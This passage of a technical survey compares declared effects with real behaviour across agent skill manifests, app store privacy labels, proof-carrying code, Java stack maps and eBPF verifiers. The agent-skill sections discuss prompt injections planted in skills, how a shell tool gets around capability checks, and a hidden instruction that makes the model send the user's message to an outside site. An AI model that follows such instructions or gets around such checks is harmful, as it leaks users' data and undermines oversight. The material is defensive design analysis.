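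SkillFortify's test results don't settle how well the check works. Bhardwaj generated 540 artificial skills, half of them malicious, and the program flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones and none of the harmless ones. These results measure how well it recognises known attack patterns, not how often a declaration matches a skill's real effects. Bhardwaj also expects a cautious analysis to raise some false alarms, and attributes their absence partly to the artificial harmless skills, which lack the commands and network calls of real ones.

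The design includes a sandbox that would check every action against the declaration, but the current version does not contain the sandbox. The design also comes with a proof of what the sandbox would guarantee.

### A skill that writes to its cache

SkillFortify examines a skill before it runs. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, also covers what the model does while using it. The paper divides a skill into a script side, which is ordinary code and open to static analysis, and a model side, which no code analysis can predict. Three layers of checks apply:

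1. A static analysis finds every effect that the scripts could have and compares these effects with the manifest.
2. The program that forwards the model's tool calls refuses any call whose capability is not in the manifest.
3. A solver looks for a sequence of up to 100 tool calls in which something changes without an approved entry in the log.

In the first layer, the analysis treats eval, similar functions, and any unexamined program that a script starts as capable of any effect. A script that uses any of these can't pass unless the analysis can show that the code calling them never runs.

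Metere illustrates the layers with a skill called summarise-fetched-html. It fetches a web page from example.com, stores the page in a cache folder and reads it from there to write a summary. The author declares network access and cache reading. The static analysis finds a third effect:

- D = {connect to *.example.com, read ./.cache/}
- E = {connect to *.example.com, read ./.cache/, write ./.cache/}
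- E ∖ D = {write ./.cache/}

The skill fails, and the operator (the person deploying it) has two ways to fix it.

The first is to add cache writing to the manifest. E then equals D, and the script can stay as it is. But the manifest also governs the second layer, so the model may now write to the cache directly for any task in the instructions, even though only one line of the script needed that capability.

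The operator can instead change the script, for example by keeping the page in memory. E then contains only the network connection, so the skill passes with its old manifest. The subset test will not catch that the manifest now declares cache reading the script never does, so the operator should remove that entry too.

Metere's operator widens the manifest, which is reasonable for a cache but would be a mistake if the undeclared effect were an upload. The analysis can't distinguish these cases because it only detects that an effect is missing from the manifest and doesn't determine whether the skill should have it.

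The example also depends on how the analysis classifies a write. Metere's capability list distinguishes reversible from irreversible writes, and the analysis classifies this one as reversible. But Metere's rule for Python treats opening a file for writing as irreversible, so if the script did that, adding a reversible write to the manifest would not be enough.

After the change, the skill passes all three layers and receives the highest of Metere's four trust levels. From then on, the agent no longer asks the user before irreversible actions that the manifest covers, so a false pass would remove the prompt that might have caught the error. The skill includes the results as evidence, which the agent's software checks again before accepting it.

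The software that Metere has released falls short of this design. By default, its static analysis searches the scripts for text patterns, so it can miss effects that the patterns don't cover, while the proof for the first layer assumes that the analysis misses none. The third layer tries sequences of calls one by one. With three capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 65,536 sequences of 8 calls but 4^100, or about 10^60, sequences of 100 calls, so the released version could not complete the search in the example. Metere allows stronger tools, such as the solver Z3, to replace these parts.

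The main theorem, that no undeclared capability appears anywhere in a session's record, is also slightly too strong, because Metere's definition of the record includes calls that the software refused. A model can always request something undeclared, so the second layer can't keep such requests out of the record. It can ensure that they are never carried out, which is what a user needs.

### Instructions in prose

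The scripts may be the smaller part of a skill. Suppose a weather skill has no code for saving anything, but its SKILL.md contains the sentence "Remember each city for next time." An agent might follow this by writing a file with its own tools. Whether this effect occurs depends on how the model interprets the sentence.

Bhardwaj places such effects outside SkillFortify's guarantee. The program searches the prose for addresses, commands and words associated with file operations, and it caught 21 of the 24 artificial skills with planted prompt injections. But "remember" is not a file operation, so SkillFortify could infer NONE for the filesystem and pass the skill. The guarantee effectively depends on the instructions leading to no effects beyond those visible in the text, an assumption that is hard to justify for a file whose purpose is to direct an agent.

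Metere makes almost no assumption about the prose, because the second layer treats the model as an adversary that may request anything. When the agent tries to write a file, the software checks the call against the manifest and refuses it if writing is undeclared, whether or not the prose mentions a file.

This works only if every call passes through the check and the software identifies its capability correctly. A general shell tool can break the second condition. If the manifest allows the model to start programs, the model can write a command that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, and the software treats this as a permitted request to start a program. The static analysis never examined that command because it was not in the skill's scripts. For the many skills that need a shell, the manifest would have to restrict which commands may run, or a sandbox would have to limit what those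 commands can access.

Even a perfect capability check doesn't establish what a skill uses its capabilities for. For example, summarise-fetched-html could include an instruction to add the user's last message to the address the model fetches. The skill would then send private text to example.com using only the network access it had declared, and would pass all three layers. AgentBox has the same limit, as the time server showed. Metere mentions a simpler case, in which the model reveals sensitive information in an ordinary message on the user's screen and uses no capability.

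A language model could compare the prose with the scripts, as DCIChecker does for tools, but here the harmful instruction may have no matching code, so someone has to judge whether the instruction itself is acceptable. Pandey and colleagues suggest using inferred capabilities to choose which skills to review this way. In their sample, 397 skills could both access credentials and use the network, and 628 combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. They consider these groups small enough for people to read. A reviewer could not have found the first group from the skill authors' allowed-tools lists, which have no term for credentials.

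## App store privacy labels: developers' declarations compared with app behaviour

Apple has shown privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to Google Play in 2022. Developers fill in both themselves. Researchers have compared these labels with what apps send over the network, with privacy policies and with app code. They have also asked developers how errors got into the labels.

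### What developers declare

The labels mainly cover one effect, sending the user's data off the phone. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* requires developers to list each type of data the app collects, such as email addresses or precise location, and the purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. Developers must also state whether anyone links the data to the user's identity or uses it to track the user across other companies' apps. Google asks about similar data types and purposes, distinguishes data "collected" from data "shared" with other companies, and adds questions about encryption and deletion.

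In both stores, the developer must also declare the data that third-party code in the app collects. Much of this code comes in SDKs, which are often ready-made libraries for jobs such as showing advertisements or counting users.

Suppose the weather tool were a phone app with the same three effects. The two stores would treat them as follows.

| Effect | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast query, if the service keeps the city only long enough to answer | Exempt | On the developer's form, but not on the public label |
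| Saving the city on the phone | Exempt | Exempt |
| Report to the analytics company | Collected, for analytics | Collected, for analytics; also "shared", unless the company only processes data on the developer's behalf |

Two of these rules depend on what happens to data after it leaves the phone. Recorded traffic can show that the phone sent the city, but not whether the forecast service stored it or what the analytics company may do with it. A traffic audit can therefore report a violation where there is none.

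Google's form must also cover every version of the app currently distributed, in every region. If the app contains the analytics SDK only in Brazil, the developer still has to declare it worldwide. A tester in Europe would never see the data leave the phone, even though the label would be correct.

### What the stores check

Apple will not accept a new app or an update without a label. It describes the information as "self-reported by the developer" in *About privacy information on the App Store*, a page for users. Neither this page nor the guide for developers mentions a penalty for a false label. Developers can change their answers at any time without submitting a new version of the app.

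Google reviews the form along with the app, but warns developers that the review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their answers. If Google finds a misrepresentation, it requires a correction and can block updates or remove the app. Developers can also pay an outside laboratory for a security review and display a badge, but that review may not cover the accuracy of the form either.

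Google makes some comparisons between labels and app behaviour. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) quotes a notice that one developer received: "We detected user data transmitted off device that you have not disclosed". The developer had until 22 August 2022 to comply before Google began rejecting updates. This is the subset test, which checks that the data an app is seen to transmit is among the data declared. Some developers noticed that Google does not check the reverse, whether the app transmits all the data declared.

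### Labels compared with network traffic

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data these apps sent. The researchers collected 366,685 apps and used a quick static analysis to find those most worth running. An app qualified if its code contained the name of a system function that returns sensitive data, or if its label disagreed with its privacy policy. They selected 6,332 such apps, and 5,102 ran successfully on iPhones with Apple's restrictions removed.

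Their program, also called Lalaine, tapped through each app for three minutes while recording the values that system functions returned and decrypting the app's network traffic. If the phone's advertising identifier appeared in both, the app had sent it. To find data that doesn't come from a system function, such as an email address the user types in, Lalaine searched the traffic for 197 keywords.

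Apple's labels also state purposes, which are harder to observe. Lalaine inferred them with a classifier that used 13 clues, including who owned the receiving domain and which company's code had requested the data. Xiao and colleagues checked 1,000 of the classifier's answers by hand and found 94.3% of them correct.

They counted three kinds of mismatch, and one app could have several.

| Mismatch | Meaning | Apps | Share |
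|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | The app sends data that the label omits | 3,281 | 64% |
| Contrary | The label lists the data but omits a real purpose and gives one that Lalaine did not find | 1,628 | 32% |
| Inadequate | The label lists the data and some of the real purposes, but not all | 677 | 13% |

At least one mismatch appeared in 3,423 apps (67%). The researchers chose apps that handled sensitive data or already looked inconsistent, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole App Store.

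The comparisons don't count pure over-declaration, because each one starts with data that the app sent. A label that lists health data the app never collects would pass, as would a label that lists every real purpose and several invented ones. Wrongly declared purposes count only when the developer has also left out a real one.

To test Lalaine's accuracy, four students explored 81 apps by hand and found 122 mismatches in 64 of them. Lalaine reported 75 mismatches, of which 67 were correct (89%). Xiao and colleagues give its recall as 61%, though 67 out of 122 would be 55%. Either way, it missed a large share of the mismatches, so a pass from Lalaine is weak evidence that a label is accurate. It often missed them because it could not get past a login screen that required a code.

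The 89% figure also depends on treating any transmission as collection. The students relied on recorded traffic too, so they could not see what the receiving server did with the data. If a service discarded the data immediately, Apple's rules would not require a declaration, but both Lalaine and the students could count the omission as a violation.

*AVP-Inspect* (2026) found a similar pattern on Apple's Vision Pro headset, where data missing from the label accounted for 1,127 violations, or 63.1% of the total. Developers most often left out diagnostic data, usage information and device identifiers. In the remaining violations, developers had explicitly denied collecting the data. *AVP-Inspect* calls these "contrary" disclosures, but Xiao and colleagues use that term for labels that state the wrong purpose, so readers can't compare the two studies type by type.

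Android results are more mixed. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compared labels with network traffic for 2,441 apps and found the two "broadly aligned". The sample included hundreds of public-sector apps, which may have less reason to include advertising SDKs. The test runs may also have missed some transmissions, which would make false labels look correct.

A checker's accuracy also depends on what information it has about the rules. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) describes an AI agent that compares an Android app's behaviour with its Data safety section and warns the user about inconsistencies. When the agent had no reference material on app functions, permissions and data categories, its false-positive rate was about 35%. An agent that isn't given Google's exemption for data processed on the phone, for example, might report the weather app's local history as undeclared collection.

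### Labels compared with privacy policies

Comparing a label with the developer's privacy policy takes less work because nobody has to run the app. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, makes this comparison for popular apps on Google Play. According to MediaPost's *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies*, the sample was the 20 most popular paid apps and the 20 most popular free apps. Only six received the top grade, "OK". Mozilla announced that the labels of nearly 80% of the apps were false or misleading. The grades reflect how serious the discrepancies were, but they don't show how many were under- or over-declarations.

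Google objected that a company-wide policy may cover many products, whereas a label describes one app. According to WIRED's *You Can't Trust App Developers' Privacy Claims on Google Play*, the researchers replied that they had used the policies that developers themselves linked to on Google Play. This shows that they didn't choose the wrong documents, but a linked policy can still cover more than one app. If a company's policy permits it to collect location data but its calculator app never does so, the app's label can correctly omit location. A disagreement between a policy and a label is a good reason to run the app, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

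Agreement between an app's privacy label and its privacy policy is also weak evidence that the label is accurate. Of the 3,281 apps in which Xiao and colleagues found undeclared data, at least 2,346 had labels consistent with their policies. Both documents omitted data that the app sent, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission. In another 238 apps, the policy disclosed the data but the label did not.

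An app's iOS and Android privacy labels can differ without either being false. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available on both platforms, in which 60% had labels that reported different practices. Some of these labels are probably false, but the two versions of an app can contain different SDKs, and Google warns that its categories may differ from those of other stores.

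*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on privacy documents, notes that most such studies compare only two sources. It describes one exception, in which researchers compared voice assistant apps' labels, policies, manifests, system settings and the permissions found by analysis. A third source gives a researcher a better chance of finding out which declaration is wrong.

### Under- and over-declaration on Google Play

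Khandelwal and colleagues looked for both over-reporting and under-reporting. They collected store data for 1.1 million Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads. Only 46.8% of these apps had a label in May 2023, almost a year after Google's deadline. *KeyDroid* (2025) found a considerably higher share about a year later, but still well below the 100% that Google requires.

Khandelwal and colleagues looked for under-declaration in the 15,000 most popular apps whose developers declared no sharing with third parties. Using a program that recognises libraries in app code, they found an advertising or analytics SDK in 42% of these apps. They treat this as clear evidence of under-reporting, but the presence of an SDK does not prove that a particular app's declaration is wrong. Google exempts transfers to companies that only process data on the developer's behalf, which may cover some analytics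 services. An app can also contain an SDK that it never activates.

Over-declaration was visible from the labels alone. The labels of more than 3,500 apps listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data collected. The label for Workplace from Meta, for instance, listed the same six purposes for text messages, installed apps and music files. Few apps need each type of data for nearly every purpose, so the developers may have ticked boxes for convenience.

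The researchers also compared labels with Android permissions. They found that 11.5% of apps declared that they collected or shared precise location without having requested a location permission, and 23.7% did the same for files and documents. Checking permissions is a better test of over-declaration than running the app, because Android blocks access without the permission, so a missing permission is evidence about every possible run. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a user can sometimes supply the same information another way, such as by choosing a single file to upload.

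Between June 2022 and May 2023, the labels of about 44,000 apps changed from declaring data collection to declaring none, and about 45,000 changed in the other direction. Some of the apps had changed their behaviour, but the similar totals also suggest that many developers were still working out how to fill in the form.

*Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) reports that 11% of 70 forms over-reported and 13% under-reported. The classification depended on how much the developer had declared, so these figures don't measure accuracy. A form that declared one data type or none counted as under-reporting, and Signal's fell into this group. A correct label for an app that collects only one type of data would therefore count as under-reporting.

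### Why developers get labels wrong

Khandelwal and colleagues emailed developers whose labels looked odd or had changed, up to 10,000 for each of three patterns. They received about 3,500 replies and kept 889 after removing automatic and non-English ones. They analysed 225 of these in detail, stopping when further replies added no new themes. The developers gave several reasons for inaccurate labels.

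| Developer's reason | Error | Did the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Believed that data collected by an SDK did not count | Under-declaration | No |
| Changed the app and forgot to update the label | Either | No |
| Declared everything because Google checks only for undeclared data | Over-declaration | Yes |
| Declared collection because Google would not otherwise publish the app | Over-declaration, in the developer's view | Yes |
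| Declared a practice that the app might adopt later | Over-declaration | Yes |

The developers who admitted to knowingly inaccurate labels had declared more data than their apps collected. One explained that "it is safe to declare all possible data collected", including phone numbers that the company's apps did not collect. Google penalised only omissions, so over-declaring was a sensible way to avoid penalties, but users could not tell which of the declared data the apps collected.

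These replies show that an honest developer can easily publish a false label, but they can't show how many under-declarations are lies. A developer who was hiding data collection would probably not tell a researcher, and those who replied had reason to present themselves well.

One source of such errors is the word "collect". One developer wrote that the app collected no personal data and then added that it sent usage events and crash reports through Google's Firebase SDK. Google's rules count this as collection by the app, although in ordinary speech the developer might say that Google collects the data. In the study, 41% of the developers who told the researchers that they did not collect data had labels that declared collection. Some of those labels may have been correct, and the developers may have been thinking only of their own code when they answered.

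Google's form and review process also caused problems. One company's administrator, who was not a native English speaker, did not understand the word "ephemerally", and the public label then omitted data that the company believed it had declared. Other developers complained that Google rejected the form with little or no explanation and later accepted the same answers. Some kept changing their answers until Google accepted them.

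SDK providers' label instructions can mislead the developers who read them. Xiao and colleagues looked for instructions from the 30 most popular SDKs in their sample and found them for 18. They compared each set with the SDK's network traffic and judged 14 incomplete, incorrect or vague. AppsFlyer told developers that its SDK collected only coarse location, but the researchers saw it send precise coordinates. Facebook wrote only that it "may" receive certain data, and 694 of the 908 apps with its SDK did not declare what the SDK collected.

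Sometimes the person responsible for the label didn't build the app. Xiao and colleagues found false labels on 133 apps from nine app makers, companies that build apps for customers who can't program. All 15 of the mislabelled apps from Appy Pie, one of these companies, were labelled "Data Not Collected", although their descriptions and privacy policies disclosed some data collection.

Other cases are harder to explain as ignorance. An app for members of a trade union sent social security numbers to OneSignal, a company that delivers notifications. OneSignal's SDK sends such details only if the developer writes code to pass them on, so whoever wrote that code knew about the transfer. For 347 apps, developers described data used for advertising as necessary for the app to function. Even in these cases, the traffic doesn't show intent, because the person who filled in the label may not have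 spoken to the programmer or may have considered advertising a function of a free app.

Another group of apps used an exception in Apple's rules, which don't require developers to declare data that websites collect while a user browses the open web. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that opened the phone's browser and passed sensitive data to it. A Brazilian banking app, for example, put the user's precise coordinates in the web address, and the page then sent the location to nine other domains, including some owned by advertising companies. A checker would need Apple to rule on whether the exception covers these apps before counting their labels as false.

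The cause of a label error matters to a store mainly when the store decides how to respond. If an SDK is responsible, a notice that names the SDK and the data it sent gives an honest developer enough information to correct the label. A general warning that the label is inaccurate encourages developers to guess, as agent tool developers did after OpenAI's unexplained rejections.

### Apple's required-reason rule

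Apple uses a stricter procedure for a small set of system functions. The Swift Kit, a blog for app developers, lists five categories of these functions, which return details about file timestamps, disk space, system start time, stored user settings and active keyboards. Each detail is harmless alone, but a company can combine several to recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple forbids this practice, called fingerprinting, even if the user has agreed to tracking.

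Apple's *Describing use of required reason API* requires developers to give at least one approved reason for each category of required reason API their app uses, in a file called a privacy manifest. (An API is a set of functions that one program offers to others.) Apple started sending notices about missing reasons in 2023 and has refused uploads without them since 1 May 2024. In a forum thread with the same title, a developer quotes one of the earlier notices, which named the file containing the API call and the API's category.

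The check can be written as another subset test. Let U be the categories that Apple's scan finds in the code, and R the categories for which the manifest gives an approved reason. The upload passes if U ⊆ R. The scan establishes that the code uses a function, so the developer only has to supply the purpose, which the code may not show.

This procedure is well suited to catching honest mistakes that developers make about SDKs. *Privacy manifest for iOS apps*, the Kotlin programming language's guide for its users, warns that an app may call a listed function through a library without its developer knowing. Such a developer could publish a false privacy label and never find out, but under the required-reason rule the upload fails and the notice identifies the file responsible.

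Apple also requires an SDK that uses a listed function to include its own manifest, rather than rely on the one the app's developer writes. The reason for using the function therefore comes from the company that wrote the code, which is better placed to know it. According to Apple's *App Submission*, since 12 February 2025 developers who add certain privacy-sensitive SDKs to an app have had to use versions that include a manifest.

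The declared purpose still has to be taken on trust. Suppose the weather app reads the free disk space, and its developer says this is to check for room before saving a file. The scan can confirm that the app reads the disk space, but it can't rule out that the developer also adds the number to the analytics report and uses it to recognise the phone. Apple forbids this second use, since developers may use the functions and the resulting data only for the reasons they declare, but the scan would find the same function names in the code either way.

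Analysis of an app's behaviour can sometimes contradict the developer's stated purpose for collecting data. Lalaine's classifier used the data's destination and the calling code to identify third-party advertising, and found 98% of such cases in its test set. It found only 68% of product personalisation cases, because it confused them with ordinary app functions, which also send data to the developer's own server. If a weather app sent the device's disk space to such a server along with a forecast request, an outside analyst would have little evidence of why it was collected.

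A developer could presumably pass this test, like other subset tests, by declaring everything. The scan could also miss a call whose name the app assembles at runtime. Some developers will choose whichever approved reason gets the upload accepted, as some did with Google's form.

Even so, the rule makes a false declaration harder to excuse. A developer may leave a data type off a privacy label by oversight. But a developer who selects a reason after receiving a notice about a disk space call has made a specific statement about that call, and can't plausibly claim to have been unaware of it if Apple later learns that the reason is false.

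### CHABADA: comparing an app with similar apps

The required-reason scan can't judge whether a use makes sense for a particular app. In *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) tried to do this with an earlier research program, CHABADA, without asking the developer for a reason. They assumed that apps with similar descriptions should use similar functions. Sending text messages is necessary for a messaging app but suspicious for a weather app, because other weather apps don't do it.

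They applied it to 22,521 free Android apps in four steps:

1. A statistical model found 30 topics in the store descriptions, such as weather, travel or music, and measured how strongly each description belonged to each topic.
2. CHABADA grouped apps with similar topics into 32 clusters.
3. Static analysis listed the sensitive functions in each app's code, meaning those that require an Android permission. A function counted only if the app also requested the permission.
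4. Within each cluster, a second model learned which functions were normal and ranked the apps by how far they departed from that norm.

A guide to London restaurants stood out. Like other travel apps, it used the phone's location and the internet, but it also retrieved the user's accounts, phone number and device identifier. It sent these to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

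Gorla and colleagues read the descriptions and code of the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all. They judged 42 (26%) to be malicious, meaning that the app secretly acted against its user's interests. Another 20 (13%) did something sensitive that their descriptions didn't explain but that wasn't clearly harmful. The other 98 (61%) were benign. Some of these were in the wrong cluster, such as a keyboard app whose long list of supported languages put it among the language courses. Others had unusual features that their descriptions fully disclosed.

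In a second test, CHABADA classified apps that included known malware absent from its training data. It flagged 56% of the malicious apps and 16% of the benign ones. Because there were far more benign apps, about 21% of its flags were correct (96.5 of 450.4, averaged over ten runs). If one app in a hundred were malicious, about 3% of the flags would be correct at the same rates. A store could use such a program to choose apps for human review, but not to reject them automatically.

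The method also treats common behaviour as acceptable. So many apps in a cluster about money contained advertising SDKs that CHABADA flagged two poker games for *not* accessing sensitive data. If most weather apps reported their users' cities to analytics companies, the weather app in the example would look normal, however misleading its label was.

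## Proof-carrying code: authors supply evidence that a checker can verify

An app developer who fills in a privacy label makes a claim and leaves others to find the evidence for or against it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the author supply the evidence instead. In their method, called proof-carrying code, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. The recipient checks the proof with a small piece of software before running the program, and doesn't need to trust the author or even know who wrote it.

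Proof-carrying code was designed for the kernel, the core of an operating system. Users sometimes want to run their own code inside the kernel because it is faster there, but a mistake in that code can crash the machine or expose other people's data.

### From a safety policy to a checked program

The recipient first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts:

- a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, the safety predicate, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe;
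- the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use;
- a precondition, which states what the recipient guarantees whenever it calls the program.

The author and the recipient then take these steps:

1. The author writes the program and computes its safety predicate.
2. The author proves the predicate, by any method, and attaches the proof to the program.
3. The recipient computes the predicate again from the code it received.
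4. The recipient checks that every step of the proof follows an allowed rule and that the last step is this predicate.
5. If the proof is valid, the recipient runs the program without further checks.

In Necula and Lee's first example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is nonzero. The kernel passes the code the tag's address, r0, and the data is 8 bytes after the tag. The user's program adds 1 to the data if the tag is nonzero.

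The procedure works backwards from the program's last instruction. A read at address a adds the requirement read(a), a write adds write(a), and a branch makes the requirements after it conditional. For this program the result, slightly simplified, is

read(r0 + 8) ∧ read(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ write(r0 + 8)).

The precondition states that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable and that r0 + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero. The proof therefore needs to show little more than that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. The program and its proof took up 340 bytes, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

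Suppose an attacker removes the branch that tests the tag. The predicate that the recipient computes from the altered code now requires write(r0 + 8) whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't prove this new predicate, and the attacker can't write one that does, because the precondition doesn't make the data writable when the tag is zero. Altered code can pass the check only if it still obeys the policy.

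A valid proof establishes that every actual effect is in P, the set of effects the policy permits (A ⊆ P). If "read-only" were defined precisely enough, it could serve as such a policy, and a valid proof would show that the label is accurate. A missing or invalid proof shows very little, because the program may be safe even if its author failed to prove it.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that inspect each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. Under their policy, a filter could read the message and a small scratch area but write only to the scratch area. Every filter also had to finish, so they prohibited loops by forbidding backward jumps. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions.

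| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Without a programmer's help, a simple theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, thousands of times as long as the kernel would need to check it. The prover sometimes could not finish a proof until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic, though by the end it handled most practical filters without help.

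Necula and Lee ran the four filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times as fast as filters for the standard BSD Packet Filter, which the kernel interprets instruction by instruction while checking each memory access. Much of that gain comes from replacing an interpreter with hand-tuned machine code. A comparison with software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code, better measures the time saved by the proof itself. The same four filters ran about 25% faster without these checks than with them.

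The recipient checks the proof only once. For the TCP filter, the time saved exceeded the time spent on this check after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreted filter and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. That network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so 28,000 would arrive in under half a minute.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

To find a proof, the author has to choose which rules to apply, in what order, and which intermediate facts to establish. There may be endless possibilities, and no program can find a proof or rule one out in every case. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by the stated rule. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, and they point out that programmers who distrust it could write their own.

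The author's honesty doesn't matter because the checker rejects any proof step that doesn't follow, whoever wrote it. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only where a program came from. Necula and Lee note that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

The method is also consistent with the rule that no analysis can decide the effects of every program, because the checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid, and it may reject safe programs. An author who can't prove a program safe can rewrite it or add a run-time check that makes the proof easier. For example, a test before each list access makes it easy to prove that the program never reads past the end.

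A long proof can still take a long time to check. Necula and Lee warn that proofs could grow exponentially with the size of the program, especially in code with many branches in a row, although the proofs in their own examples did not.

Loops cause a different problem because a proof has to cover any number of repetitions. It therefore needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the start of the loop. When Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop, they had to write the invariant by hand. The routine and its proof came to 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), a program that adds up the numbers in a list also comes with an invariant, which states the types of the loop's variables. Necula expected that for larger programs, compilers would have to produce such proofs while translating the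 code.

### A read-only proof for a function with a loop

The following hypothetical function lists a user's unread notes. It receives ten notes and writes the positions of the unread ones into ten output cells, out[0] to out[9].

```
i = 0
k = 0
while i < 10:          # invariant: 0 ≤ k ≤ i
    if notes[i] is unread:
        out[k] = i
        k = k + 1
    i = i + 1
return k
```

Under the "read-only" policy, the function may read the ten notes but may write only to the ten answer cells. Only the write to out[k] could break this rule. If k were 10 at that line, the function would write to whatever comes next in memory, which might be the first note.

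The author supplies the invariant 0 ≤ k ≤ i, which holds because the function finds at most one unread note per round. From the code and the invariant, the checker computes five conditions:

| Condition | Statement to prove |
|---|---|
| The invariant holds at the start | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 |
| The read is allowed | If 0 ≤ k ≤ i and i < 10, then 0 ≤ i < 10 |
| The write is allowed | If 0 ≤ k ≤ i and i < 10, then 0 ≤ k < 10 |
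| The invariant survives an unread note | If 0 ≤ k ≤ i, then 0 ≤ k + 1 ≤ i + 1 |
| The invariant survives any other note | If 0 ≤ k ≤ i, then 0 ≤ k ≤ i + 1 |

The proof of the third condition has three steps. The invariant gives k ≤ i, and the loop's test gives i < 10. The rule "from a ≤ b and b < c, conclude a < c" then gives k < 10. The checker confirms that the two earlier facts have the form the rule requires, and this check doesn't depend on why k was compared with i. The other conditions are just as easy to check.

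Without the invariant, the checker would have to infer that comparison itself. A simple analysis that keeps a separate range for each variable would show that i stays below 10 in the loop, but it would show only that k starts at 0 and sometimes grows, so the checker would have to reject the function. The checker could instead follow every possible run, but ten notes that may each be read or unread give 2^10 = 1,024 runs, and twenty give more than a million.

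A false invariant doesn't help a dishonest author. If the author claims that k is always 0, the write is easy to justify, but the fourth condition requires k + 1 = 0, which has no proof. An invariant that is true but too weak, such as 0 ≤ i, is not enough to justify the write.

The author also can't hide an extra effect. If the function also marks each note as read, the checker finds that write in the code and computes a sixth condition, that notes[i] is among the answer cells. No valid proof of this condition exists, so the function can't pass as read-only.

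This example covers only memory. To cover files and networks, the policy would have to specify which system functions a read-only program may call and which arguments it may pass. The policy would still need the memory rules, because a program that can write anywhere in memory could alter its own code and then call any function.

### Stack maps in Java

Java divides the work in the same way to check a simpler property. A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, instructions for a program called the Java virtual machine. Before running bytecode from an unknown source, the virtual machine checks that the bytecode uses each value according to its type. A program that could treat an ordinary number as an object's address might bypass Java's access controls.

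The original verifier inferred these types itself. It followed the bytecode along its possible paths, combined the types wherever paths met, and repeated this until the types stopped changing. Besson, Jensen and Turpin (2008), in *Computing stack maps with interfaces*, contrast it with a "lightweight" verifier that only checks the result of such an analysis, a stack map supplied with the bytecode. Engineers first developed the lightweight verifier for devices with little memory and processing power, such as mobile phones, and standard Java later adopted it.

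A stack map lists the types of a method's variables and temporary values at certain positions in its bytecode. *Understanding The StackMapTable Method Attribute* (2025) shows a short method in which the instruction at position 7 compares a variable with 20 and may jump to position 13. If it doesn't jump, the method changes the variable and then reaches position 13. The stack map has one entry, which lists the variable as an integer at position 13.

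The virtual machine reads the instructions and the map together, from start to finish. At position 7, it checks that the current types match the entry for position 13, and it checks again when it reaches position 13 from position 12. It does not need to compute what the two paths have in common. If the entry falsely listed the variable as an object, the check at position 7 would fail, because an integer is not an object. According to Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format*, a method is type-safe only if the entire combined sequence of instructions and map entries passes such checks.

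The author can also run a more thorough analysis without complicating the checker. Java's verifiers ignored interfaces (lists of methods that a class promises to provide) and left the virtual machine to check them while the program ran. Besson and colleagues built an analyser that checks interfaces before the program runs and simplifies its results into a stack map that an almost unchanged checker can read. Bytecode from ordinary Java programs then no longer needs the run-time checks.

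For files in the first format with stack maps, a virtual machine could infer the types if the check failed. OpenJDK (2019) specifies that a machine that ever did this had to do it every time the check failed. An incorrect map might therefore delay a correct program without stopping it. Stack maps are still in use, and OpenJDK (2026) revises their description for a preview feature of the virtual machine.

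Most Java programmers never see a stack map, because the compiler writes it. The compiler can do this because it has already worked out the types to translate the program. It has no comparable record of whether a method should delete files, and a method that deletes every file it can access may have a valid stack map.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

Linux lets users with sufficient privileges load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel for tasks such as monitoring network traffic. The kernel's eBPF verifier, a static analyser, must first establish that a program accesses only permitted memory and always finishes. According to *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026), a presentation about the equivalent component in a networking toolkit, such analysers may reject some valid programs but must never accept a dangerous one.

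Some of the rejected programs are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes. The second starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value, which loses the relation between the second record's start and its length. It calculates that the record starts somewhere from 0 to 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, concludes that it might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program. A simple analysis of the note-listing function would also lose the relation between two values.

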